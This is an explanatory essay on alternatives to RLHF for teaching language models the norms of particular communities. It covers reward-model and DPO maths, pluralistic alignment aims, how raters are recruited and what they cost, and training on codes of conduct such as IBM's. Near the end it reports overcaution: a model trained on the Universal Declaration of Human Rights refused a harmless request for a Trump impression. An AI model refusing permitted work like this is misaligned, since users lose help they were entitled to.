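# Alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback for encoding community norms in language models

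## Community norms and the standard way of training a model's behaviour

Developers of large language models have to teach them how to behave, such as which questions to answer, which to decline and how blunt to be. Most developers do this using judgements from paid raters. Those raters seldom belong to the group that will use the model, and groups differ a good deal in what they consider a good answer.

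A hypothetical user wants to lose ten kilos by the summer and asks how little they can safely eat. On a forum run by doctors, members would expect a calorie range, a source for it and probably a question about existing illnesses. In a peer support group for people recovering from eating disorders, moderators might delete the same calorie range, and a good reply might not mention food at all. A model that always gives the same answer will be wrong for at least one of these communities.

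Real groups can be further apart than that. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image and grouped the users into six communities by who retweeted whom. One community glorified thinness and shared tips for disordered eating, while another attacked diet culture and the people who glorify eating disorders. Few people would want a model to adopt the norms of the thinness community, so a model that follows a community's norms does not necessarily behave well.

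A general-purpose model does not reliably pick up what a particular group expects. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 17,341 requests for help from five Reddit forums about recovery from opioid use. They compiled the forums' norms from the posted rules, 61 research articles, and a comparison of the best-scored and worst-scored replies to 50 posts. A second language model, validated with human help, then checked the answers against these norms. About 35% broke the norm against telling people what to do, and 40% did not fit what the person had asked for, though 85% avoided giving too much information. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the rates for current models may well differ. But even better models will lack the lived experience that members of these forums expect helpers to share.

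### Norms, values and written rules

A norm is a group's rule about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in a given situation. This is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), which adds that a rule can work even if nobody has codified it. Norms cover theft, broken promises and how close to stand to someone during a conversation.

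*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to an end. In the paper's example, someone is picking a restaurant for an evening with an old friend. Whether the place is open matters only instrumentally, but whether it allows for an intimate conversation reflects what the person cares about, so that criterion counts as a value. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes values as the deeper ideals that guide a community in making and enforcing its norms. Groups can therefore share a value and still have opposite norms. For example, the doctors and the support group both care about the health of the person asking, but they disagree about whether a number helps.

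Communities also have written rules, such as a code of conduct or the text in a forum's sidebar. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe one way to separate norms from other rules, which is to ask whether the relevant community practises or accepts them. On that view, a posted rule that everyone ignores is not a norm, and many norms are unwritten.

*The Language of Approval* (2025) compared the posted rules of five online communities with the wording that earned members' approval. Nearly all the rules dealt with who may post, how to format a post and how to stay civil. The study estimated that using numbers, drawing comparisons, explaining causes and talking about the future all raised approval, but the rules hardly mentioned any of these. Moderators also rely on unwritten rules, and *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) cites evidence of this from Reddit,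 Twitch and WhatsApp groups. Some norms are also very local. Hate speech is prohibited across Reddit, but only certain subreddits ban links to Wikipedia. Even written rules leave room for interpretation because, as *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out, the criteria for deciding whether a post breaks them are often vague.

What a group does can also differ from what its members think ought to be done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a widespread habit but not a social norm on this account, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. These expectations can be mistaken.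 In one study from the 1970s, every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

Each source of training data captures only part of a norm. Posts show what members do, while a code of conduct records what someone in the group, perhaps years ago, said they ought to do. Upvotes seem closer to approval, but Edelman and colleagues object that observed choices mix values with impulse, fashion and social pressure, and nothing in the data separates them.

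### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. If many people in the data answer a question one way and a few answer it another way, the training objective pushes the model to produce both answers in roughly those proportions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pretrained models partly match the spread of opinion in their data. But predicting text is different from helping someone, and a pretrained model may well respond to a question with more questions.

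The standard method for closing this gap comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its three steps turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. This produced a dataset of about 13,000 pairs of prompts and answers. OpenAI then trained the model to predict the next token, much as in pretraining, but on examples of the kind of answer it wanted the model to give.

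Next comes the reward model. Writing a good answer is slow, and judging one is quicker, so the contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which σ is the logistic function:

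P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training changes the two rewards more. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability.

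The formula also shows what happens when groups disagree. Suppose the doctors prefer the answer with the calorie range nine times in ten and the support group prefers it one time in ten. If the developer pools equal numbers of judgements from both, the calorie range wins half its comparisons, and the best-fitting rewards for the two answers are identical, which matches neither group's view. If four-fifths of the judgements come from doctors, the calorie range wins 74% of the time. The gap in reward is then about 1.0, down from the 2.2 that doctors alone would produce, but the support group still gets the doctors' answer. These results assume that the reward model has no information about who made each judgement, which is usually the case.

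The last step is reinforcement learning, which gives the whole procedure its name: reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them in this case, and the reward model scores them with no human involved. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is, in essence, this:

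reward − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the SFT model)

The subtracted term penalises the new model for drifting from the SFT model. An answer that the new model makes much more likely than the SFT model did needs a higher reward to offset the penalty, and the constant β sets how much higher. Without the penalty, the model can over-optimise, producing odd text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

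Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". *Whose Alignment?* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant approach and makes the related criticism that developers often apply it to aggregated preferences, which may build in a consensus where institutions differ.

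Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut through the same procedure. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024), which uses DPO to train models on the preferences of subreddits, describes it as implicitly optimising the same objective as RLHF with more stability. DPO needs pairs of answers, one better and one worse, but no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model as a reference. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference, and the two answers' scores go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is 1 and the model has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, relative to the reference, the scores differ by log 4 and the model assigns an 80% chance to the rater's choice. A smaller β lets the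 model move further from the reference, because it needs a bigger shift in probabilities to reach the same confidence. The judgements can come from contractors, members of a community or another model.

### What a model for varied groups could aim at

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the usual definitions of three ways a model can respect differences between groups. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when asked to. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a particular population would.

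Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The Overton model presents the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for no change. The steerable model, when told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, argues consistently from that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% over the options, repeated samples from the distributional model split in the same proportions.

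Each aim carries a different risk. Laying out every view can give a fringe position more standing than it deserves. Steering a model by a broad label such as nationality encourages stereotypes. A model that matches a population repeats its harmful opinions at the rate people hold them. Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim to have met any of these aims means little until someone states whose preferences the model is measured against. In their hypothetical, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option. A model that reverses these figures still predicts 50% support overall, which is correct for the whole population even though the prediction for each group is badly wrong.

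Steering is the natural fit for a model that serves one community, but it is difficult. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models a profile of a Reddit community, a post and an average of four replies, and asked which reply the community would prefer. The best model was right 40% of the time, while guessing among four replies would give 25%. The models included GPT-4o and Grok-4, and newer systems may score higher. Accuracy may also not be enough, because a model can reach the group's answer without using the group's reasons, and could then differ from the group in a case that nobody tested. *Whose Alignment?* reports that, in one domain, models with very different scores for following an organisation's decision process reached similar accuracy in their outputs.

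Standard training seems to work against the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared several pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on international survey questions. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance between the model's spread of answers and that of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical. Nearly all the other models moved in the same direction. These were small or early models, and distance from the public is not always a problem. A support forum with a firm rule against calorie counts, for example, would not benefit from a model that breaks the rule as often as the public would. The Overton aim, by contrast, appears to be compatible with RLHF. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using it to train a single small model to present several perspectives. RLHF therefore does not have to force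 one view on everybody, and much depends on whose judgements go in and what the developer rewards.

A developer has four main alternatives to buying those judgements from contractors. The first is to train the model on the community's written rules, for example in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads documents about its intended values. The second is to give a written list of principles, called a constitution, to an AI judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a human rater. The third is to train on the community's own posts, along with signs of acceptance such as upvotes, replies and moderators' decisions to leave a post up. The fourth is to leave the main model unchanged and keep the norms in a prompt or an adapter, a small set of added weights.

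## The case for paid human raters

People can often tell that an answer is wrong for their group before they can explain why. A member of the eating disorder support group might reject an answer that contains no numbers but congratulates the user on their willpower. Perhaps nobody thought to write a rule against that, and banning praise for willpower would also exclude some good replies. The member only has to read the whole answer in the context of the question and prefer another one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites an early description of RLHF as useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate," which seems to be true of many community norms.

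A developer can also recruit raters from the group itself. This matters most for small communities, because in Lin and Wei's tests, models predicted a community's preferred reply less accurately when the community had fewer subscribers.

Some evidence suggests that people's stated principles are a poor guide to their choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants first rated how important it was for a language model to be factual, creative and so on. Each was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without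 guidelines on what made an answer good. They then rated their reasons for choosing the winner. These reasons correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey. Kirk and colleagues note that the task's design might explain this, but the result is also consistent with people recognising good answers more easily than they can specify them.

### What a rater's judgement is for

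Whether community members make better raters than outsiders depends on what the developer wants to learn. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide, so the ideal rater agrees with the developer. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to make decisions that bind the developer, because they represent the people affected.

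A developer that wants evidence of what the support group thinks should hire a cross-section of the group, or people who know it very well. It should not dismiss raters for disagreeing with its staff, since that throws away the information it is paying for. Disagreement among the raters is not necessarily an error either, because the group itself may be split. If the raters are also to have authority, they have to be a random or representative sample, and the developer has to agree to be bound by them, because on Coyne's account a lone rater has no authority.

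Coyne mainly recommends splitting the judging into parts and choosing a role for each. In the dieting example, a developer could pay dietitians to judge whether a calorie range is safe, and members of the support group to judge whether an answer should mention one.

### Who the raters are

The raters for InstructGPT mostly applied the judgement of OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared these labels and rankings with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about cultural groups because, for legal reasons, it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria. Once hired,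 the raters followed the researchers' written instructions and asked about hard cases in a shared chat room.

Only 19 raters answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Screening does not seem to explain this, because a separate set of raters from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77% of the time. The learned preferences also carried over to new people. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. A few dozen contractors can therefore stand in fairly well for other contractors, but the experiment did not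 test whether they can stand in for a forum of people in recovery.

Some of the disagreement between raters is probably due to haste or error. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on 65 to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Members of a community could also discuss hard cases, although quieter members might give way.

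Developers now disclose much less about their raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined public documents on six model families from five companies and found that nearly all the detail about hiring came from the early papers. In the 2025 documents for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the survey, the companies did not explain whether or how they used human preference data. Anthropic, at least, still pays for human work. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for Claude 4, which lists data from labelling services and paid contractors. *Anthropic*, a third-party summary of the company's April 2026 system card, mentions workers from data platforms who select preferred answers, but neither source identifies the workers.

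News reports suggest that vendors increasingly recruit by profession. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports on Mercor, a vendor that says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One writer sat an interview with an AI system, then agreed to a background check and monitoring software. Her managers did not tell her whose model she was training. Her work on a later project included judging whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate in conversations with users who seemed to be Malaysian and Vietnamese people practising their English.

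Figures on where raters live are rare. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that 56% of one vendor's annotators were in India and 24% in Nigeria, but they worked on computer-use tasks and did not rank chatbot answers.

Recruiting raters by profession might work well enough for a doctors' forum. But people do not list membership of a peer support group on a CV, and these reports contain no evidence that vendors look for it.

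### How much the choice of raters matters

In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models depended on who was judging. One small Llama model fell seven places when only ratings from participants in Asia were counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa. Some of this is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that different random samples of 100 people often produced different top-ranked models.

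They then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. The model chosen by 100 randomly drawn American men tended to suit the whole American sample less well than the one chosen by 100 representative Americans. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the whole sample was slightly higher than with representative choosers, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer that looked only at the average would have preferred the white panel. Even the US sample's most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others picked at random.

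PRISM's sample is biased because every participant spoke English and did paid online work. PRISM shows that the choice of raters matters but does not identify the norms of any particular community.

Recruiting raters well also achieves little if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, a rater who wanted a religious one has to choose among them anyway, and the dataset doesn't record that preference.

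To see how common this problem is, the team, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country, and much more than the answers 21 models gave to the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four separate answers to a prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

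Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking a model, in a single prompt, for four responses representing diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They also tested the effect on training, using an AI judge in place of human raters. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of answers barely moved towards the value the judge favoured, while those fine-tuned on the varied sets beat the original models roughly 70 to 90% of the time.

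The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data shows where they disagree. Despite its name, the dataset covers national populations rather than communities such as forums or support groups, but the point about varied answers applies to such communities too. If every candidate answer includes a calorie range, members of the support group cannot express the preference that matters most to them.

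### Averaging, and training on who made the judgement

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B. The 30 who belong to the target group all prefer B, and the other 70 all prefer A. As with the pooled votes of the doctors and the support group, the reward model scores the majority's answer higher, here by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Hiring ten times as many raters in the same proportions would not change this gap.

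Reinforcement learning then makes the majority's advantage larger. The model shifts towards A until the penalty for drifting from the SFT model cancels the gain in reward. At that point:

odds of A over B = (odds under the SFT model) × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

Suppose the SFT model produced the two answers equally often. If β is 1, the trained model produces A 70% of the time, which matches the vote. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 in favor of A, so the model almost never produces B, even though 30 raters in 100 preferred it. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but a small β still pushes the model strongly toward A.

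The developer could give extra weight to the group's votes. Any weight above 70/30, or about 2.3, makes B win, but then the other 70 people get an answer they dislike. Conditioning avoids this trade-off by adding a label for the rater's group to the input, so that the reward depends on the group as well as the question and the answer. The same model can then rank B above A for the target group and A above B for everyone else, as long as someone supplies the right label when the model is used.

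Community preference optimisation (ComPO) is a test of this idea. Kumar and colleagues put the name of a subreddit before each question during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with β at 0.1. They used about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits, with upvotes in place of paid judgements. They compared the resulting model with one trained by DPO on the same pairs without the names.

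Paid evaluators then predicted which answer would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. They chose the ComPO answer 46.5% of the time and the other model's answer 37.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, and the results for the history subreddits were mixed. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers written for a randomly chosen subreddit won only 41 to 48% of comparisons against answers written for the correct one.

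These gains are moderate and come from a small model released in 2023. They were smaller when the question itself made the subreddit easy to guess, which makes sense because the label then adds little. Adding the subreddit's name during supervised fine-tuning alone made little difference in most subject areas. The clearer benefit came with DPO, which supports the use of preference data in particular. Perhaps the model needed examples of what a community likes less as well as what it likes.

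Conditioning still averages within the group. If only 18 of the 30 members preferred B, the conditioned model would learn B, and the other 12 would be outvoted as the whole group was before. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each community as if its members agreed.

### What a small community's preference data would cost

No study establishes how many comparisons a community needs. In ComPO, Kumar and colleagues had 2,937 training pairs from r/Conservative, the subreddit with the largest gain, so 3,000 is a reasonable number to use in a cost estimate.

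In one evaluation, raters had about ten minutes for ten comparisons and earned at least $15 an hour. PRISM took longer. Its 1,500 participants spent an average of 70 minutes each, at £9 an hour, and produced 27,172 sets of scored answers. That is about four minutes per set, including the survey and written feedback. Commercial rates are higher. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and the job board AITraining.jobs showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour in December 2026.

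| Assumptions for 3,000 comparisons | Hours of work | Raters' pay |
|---|---|---|
| One rater each, 1 minute, $15 an hour | 50 | $750 |
| Three raters each, 1 minute, $50 an hour | 150 | $7,500 |
| Three raters each, 4 minutes, $50 an hour | 600 | $30,000 |

These figures exclude vendor fees, recruitment, and the work of preparing prompts and answers. Computing costs should be minor, since Kumar and colleagues trained each of their models on a single graphics processor in 2 to 36 hours.

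The main uncertainty is whether 3,000 comparisons are enough. The r/Conservative pairs were part of a training set of about 242,000 pairs from political subreddits, and the model may have learned much of its behavior from the other pairs. Buying all 242,000 at one minute each and $50 an hour would cost about $200,000. A newer model that already writes good answers might need far fewer, but that is a guess.

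For a small community, finding enough raters may be harder than finding the money. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. At that rate, 3,000 comparisons with three raters each would need about 134 members. Kumar and colleagues wanted community members to evaluate their models but could not recruit enough, so they used people who resembled the members. For r/AskWomen, for example, they recruited women who used Reddit. They asked newcomers to browse the subreddit first. Only 13% of the evaluators used the subreddit they were evaluating every day. A smaller panel is possible, but its results are less certain. If 18 of 30 randomly chosen members prefer an answer, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the community as a whole might well prefer the other answer.

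AI judges are cheaper and upvotes are free, so paying members makes sense only if their judgements are better or more legitimate.

### Asking people to judge sensitive communities

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) object that collecting preferences can be unethical as well as expensive. Many online communities are marginalised, informal or devoted to sensitive subjects, and outsiders who define what is appropriate there may misrepresent or harm the members. An outsider comparing two answers for the eating disorder group could easily choose the one with the calorie range because it looks more informative.

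A developer can pay community members to do the judging. Researchers already recruit raters with relevant experience when that experience is easy to ask about. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) recruited people with teaching experience through Prolific and paid them £9 each to judge human and AI tutors.

Paying members largely resolves the worry about misrepresentation if the panel is reasonably typical of the group. It does less to protect those members from harm. To pick the better of two answers, someone in recovery also has to read the worse one, perhaps dozens of times. Working through a vendor could mean revealing a health condition to a company that runs background checks and monitors its workers' computers. A developer could let raters skip questions, remove the most dangerous answers beforehand and ask the community's moderators to handle recruitment,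 so that the vendor never learns who the members are. But Gerard and Volkova point out that many communities lack moderators with the time and organisational support this requires. Some members may also not want a model to learn their group's norms at all, and paying those who are willing does not secure the others' consent.

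## The case for training on a written code of conduct

Many groups already have written rules for how people should behave, such as professional codes of ethics, company conduct guidelines and forum rules. A developer can turn one of these documents into training examples without asking group members to judge a model's answers. For example, people recovering from eating disorders would not have to read dozens of bad answers about dieting.

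Supporters consider training on a written code more legitimate and cheaper than hiring raters. Raters can offer only their own opinions, while a group has often debated its code before adopting it. Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment Studio*, propose starting from rules that have "already been deliberated upon and adopted", such as laws, industry standards and company guidelines. They argue that this gives communities a say in decisions that model providers otherwise make for them. Members can also read a clause and campaign to change it, which they can't do with the numbers inside a reward model. Training on a code costs less because a language model can write most of the training examples, so the developer needs few raters or none.

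These advantages depend on who wrote the code and how. One moderator may have written a forum's rules in an evening, and a company's lawyers may have drafted its guidelines without asking the staff.

### An early experiment with 80 examples

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tried to change the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a very small dataset. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, the model was to oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. On health, it was not to diagnose anyone or recommend treatment. The eating disorder support group might accept both positions, but a forum run by doctors could hardly function under the second.

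Solaiman and Dennison then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten were on topics the model had handled badly, and included "What makes a person beautiful?" For these ten, they outlined answers that fitted their position. A professional writer produced the full answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the trained model's output was no better than her samples.

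The experiment compared three versions of GPT-3 at sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The first was the original model, and the second was a control fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to test whether good writing alone improved the answers. The third was fine-tuned on the 80 questions and answers. Each model answered 40 test questions three times. Paid evaluators, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the relevant position.

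The models trained on the 80 examples scored higher on every topic, and the largest models improved the most. The average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.58 for political questions but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of the original.

Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model did more than repeat its examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on similar text from pretraining. If so, a small dataset mainly helps a model select among norms it learned in pretraining. They accept that the method may then work less well for cultures that rarely appear in the pretraining data. It would presumably also work less well for a small forum with unusual norms.

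PALMS is also an imperfect test of training on a code, because no group had debated or adopted these positions. Solaiman and Dennison wrote them from what they called a US lens, drawing on American law and international human rights.

### How IBM turned its code into training data

Alignment Studio starts from a code that an organisation uses, IBM's Business Conduct Guidelines. The guidelines run to 46 pages and about 11,500 words, and contain 306 enforceable policies. Achintalwar and colleagues at IBM imagined a chatbot that answers employees' questions on any subject while following these policies.

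Achintalwar and colleagues reject the obvious method, training the model on the document itself, because raw text would teach the model the code's vocabulary and general patterns but provide too little signal about the policies. The code's length supports their reasoning. It has fewer than 40 words per policy, and a model trained to predict those words would mostly learn to recite them. But an employee with a question will rarely quote the relevant policy and may not know that it exists.

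The system therefore has three parts, called Framers, Instructors and Auditors. Framers produce the training data, starting with material already in the code: paragraphs with their topics, printed questions and answers, and boxes that describe a situation. This gives a small set of seed examples for two tasks, summarising and answering questions. Larger language models, such as Llama 2 70B, then use a few seeds at a time to generate new tasks and answers in a similar style.

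The models wrote 100,000 examples. The team removed malformed ones and held some back for testing, which left about 76,000 for training, an average of roughly 250 per policy. Without guidance, however, a language model might write hundreds of examples about gifts and hardly any about data processing. Achintalwar and colleagues suggest checking coverage with an ontology, a structured map of the people, organisations and relationships that the code refers to. An ontology can also fill gaps in the code. For example, a rule against working for a competitor is hard to apply without knowing which companies are competitors.

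Framers also produce scenarios, which are short situations that comply with a policy, violate it, or are ambiguous because a fact is missing. People write scenarios for a small number of policies, and language models then use these as examples to write scenarios for every policy in the code.

Instructors train the model with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. If two values in the code conflict, the developer can train a separate reward model for each value and decide how much weight to give each.

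Auditors test the result, first on a small set of prepared cases and then by red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for prompts that make the model fail. Each red-teamer sees an answer from the trained model beside one from a model that has not learned the code. The comparison sorts prompts into four cases:

| Model without the code | Model trained on the code | What the developer learns |
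|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | Follows the policy | The prompt was too easy to need special training |
| Gives the better answer | Gives the worse answer | Poor examples or conflicting values may have done harm |
| Breaks the policy | Follows the policy | The training was needed, and it worked |
| Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy | The model needs more or better examples |

For the demonstration, the team fine-tuned one of IBM's Granite models and let the models with and without this training retrieve passages from the code. In one prompt, an employee asked what inside information about IBM's new venture fund they could send to a brother with a start-up. The model without the training defined inside information but didn't answer the question. The trained model replied "None" and explained why. In another prompt, an employee asked how to balance work with volunteering on open-source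 software. The trained model told them to consult and follow IBM's guidelines on the subject, which Achintalwar and colleagues considered the better answer.

This demonstration illustrated the method but did not measure its success. Achintalwar and colleagues report neither a compliance rate nor the number of prompts in each of the four cases.

### One clause as training data

One policy in IBM's code reads: "It is your responsibility to maintain IBM confidential and proprietary information." A useful question would test this policy without quoting it. For example, an employee might ask whether they can tell an old classmate what IBM charges its largest client, as long as the classmate doesn't publish the client's name. A suitable answer would be: "No. The price is confidential even without the name. You could send him our published price list."

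The same clause can produce three scenarios. The first below is adapted from Achintalwar and colleagues, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Label | Scenario | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | A good friend asks Asha about a deal involving IBM. Asha knows it is confidential and politely declines to answer. | She reveals nothing. |
| Violating | Asha tells her friend the value of the confidential deal after he promises to keep it to himself. | His promise does not entitle him to know. |
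| Ambiguous | Asha tells her friend which company IBM plans to buy. | It depends on whether IBM has announced the purchase. |

The scenarios are deliberately similar, so a model can't label them correctly just by noticing that one mentions a friend and a business deal. The ambiguous one should teach the model to ask for the missing fact. A support group could write similar scenarios for a rule against posting numbers. A post giving a daily calorie count would violate the rule, and a post saying that the member ate twice as much as last week would be a good ambiguous case.

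*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to test models. A language model turned clauses from 15 Russian-language professional codes into scenarios, and each scenario into a request that conflicts with the clause. Each of these requests is paired with a harmless one involving the same people and setting. The harmless requests help identify models that score well by refusing everything, and they would be useful in training for the same reason. In the pricing example, the harmless request might be for help explaining the published price list to the classmate.

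However, much of a typical code is no use for training a language model. In a sample of 745 clauses from professional codes, a reader for Anichkov and colleagues judged that a piece of text could breach only about one in five. A chatbot can't breach a duty to attend training courses, for instance. About a third of the clauses contained no norm, and another 15% were too vague to apply.

### Measured results

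Models do not reliably follow professional codes by default. Anichkov and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and 11 of them produced text that broke the code in response to most requests that conflicted with it, usually without a warning. *TRIDENT* (2025) is a similar test in English, with more than 2,600 harmful prompts based on American codes for doctors and lawyers and an international code for financial analysts. Both test existing models, so they show a need for training but do not show that training on a code would meet it.

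*Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the measurements missing from Alignment Studio, using the same IBM code of conduct. The team trained a small Mistral model on data written by a larger model. They used supervised fine-tuning on 123,000 questions with answers, and DPO on another 164,000 questions with two answers each, one faithful to a passage of the code and one contradicting it. An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers with those of several other versions of the model.

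The fully trained model won 61.5% of its comparisons on average. A model trained on the raw text, with the most relevant passage added to each prompt, won 52.4%. The difference is modest, but it supports the claim that raw text is not enough. The model already won 60.3% before DPO, so nearly all the benefit came from the questions and answers.

These figures should be treated with caution because the test questions came from the same synthetic data as the training questions, which probably favoured the models trained on that data, and no human judged the answers. The comparison also didn't test the original model with the code in its prompt, which would have required no training. Oddly, adding the relevant passage to the fully trained model's prompt cut its win rate to 39%. Padhi and colleagues suspect that the passage conflicted with what the model had learned.

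They also trained a model on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and printed some of its answers. When a user asked for an impression of Donald Trump, the original model wrote one, while the trained model replied that it could not do impressions. The declaration contains no objection to impressions, so the training seems to have made the model more cautious than its source justifies.

Better-controlled evidence comes from content moderation. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 100 policies of Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social platform where they work. They first used language models to expand the policies into a 70-million-token corpus containing explanations for different readers, borderline cases, and step-by-step reasoning from an account's activity to the relevant clause and a verdict. They trained the model on this corpus and then on about 41,000 labelled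 examples. They trained a second copy on the same examples alone. Both models had the policies in their prompts.

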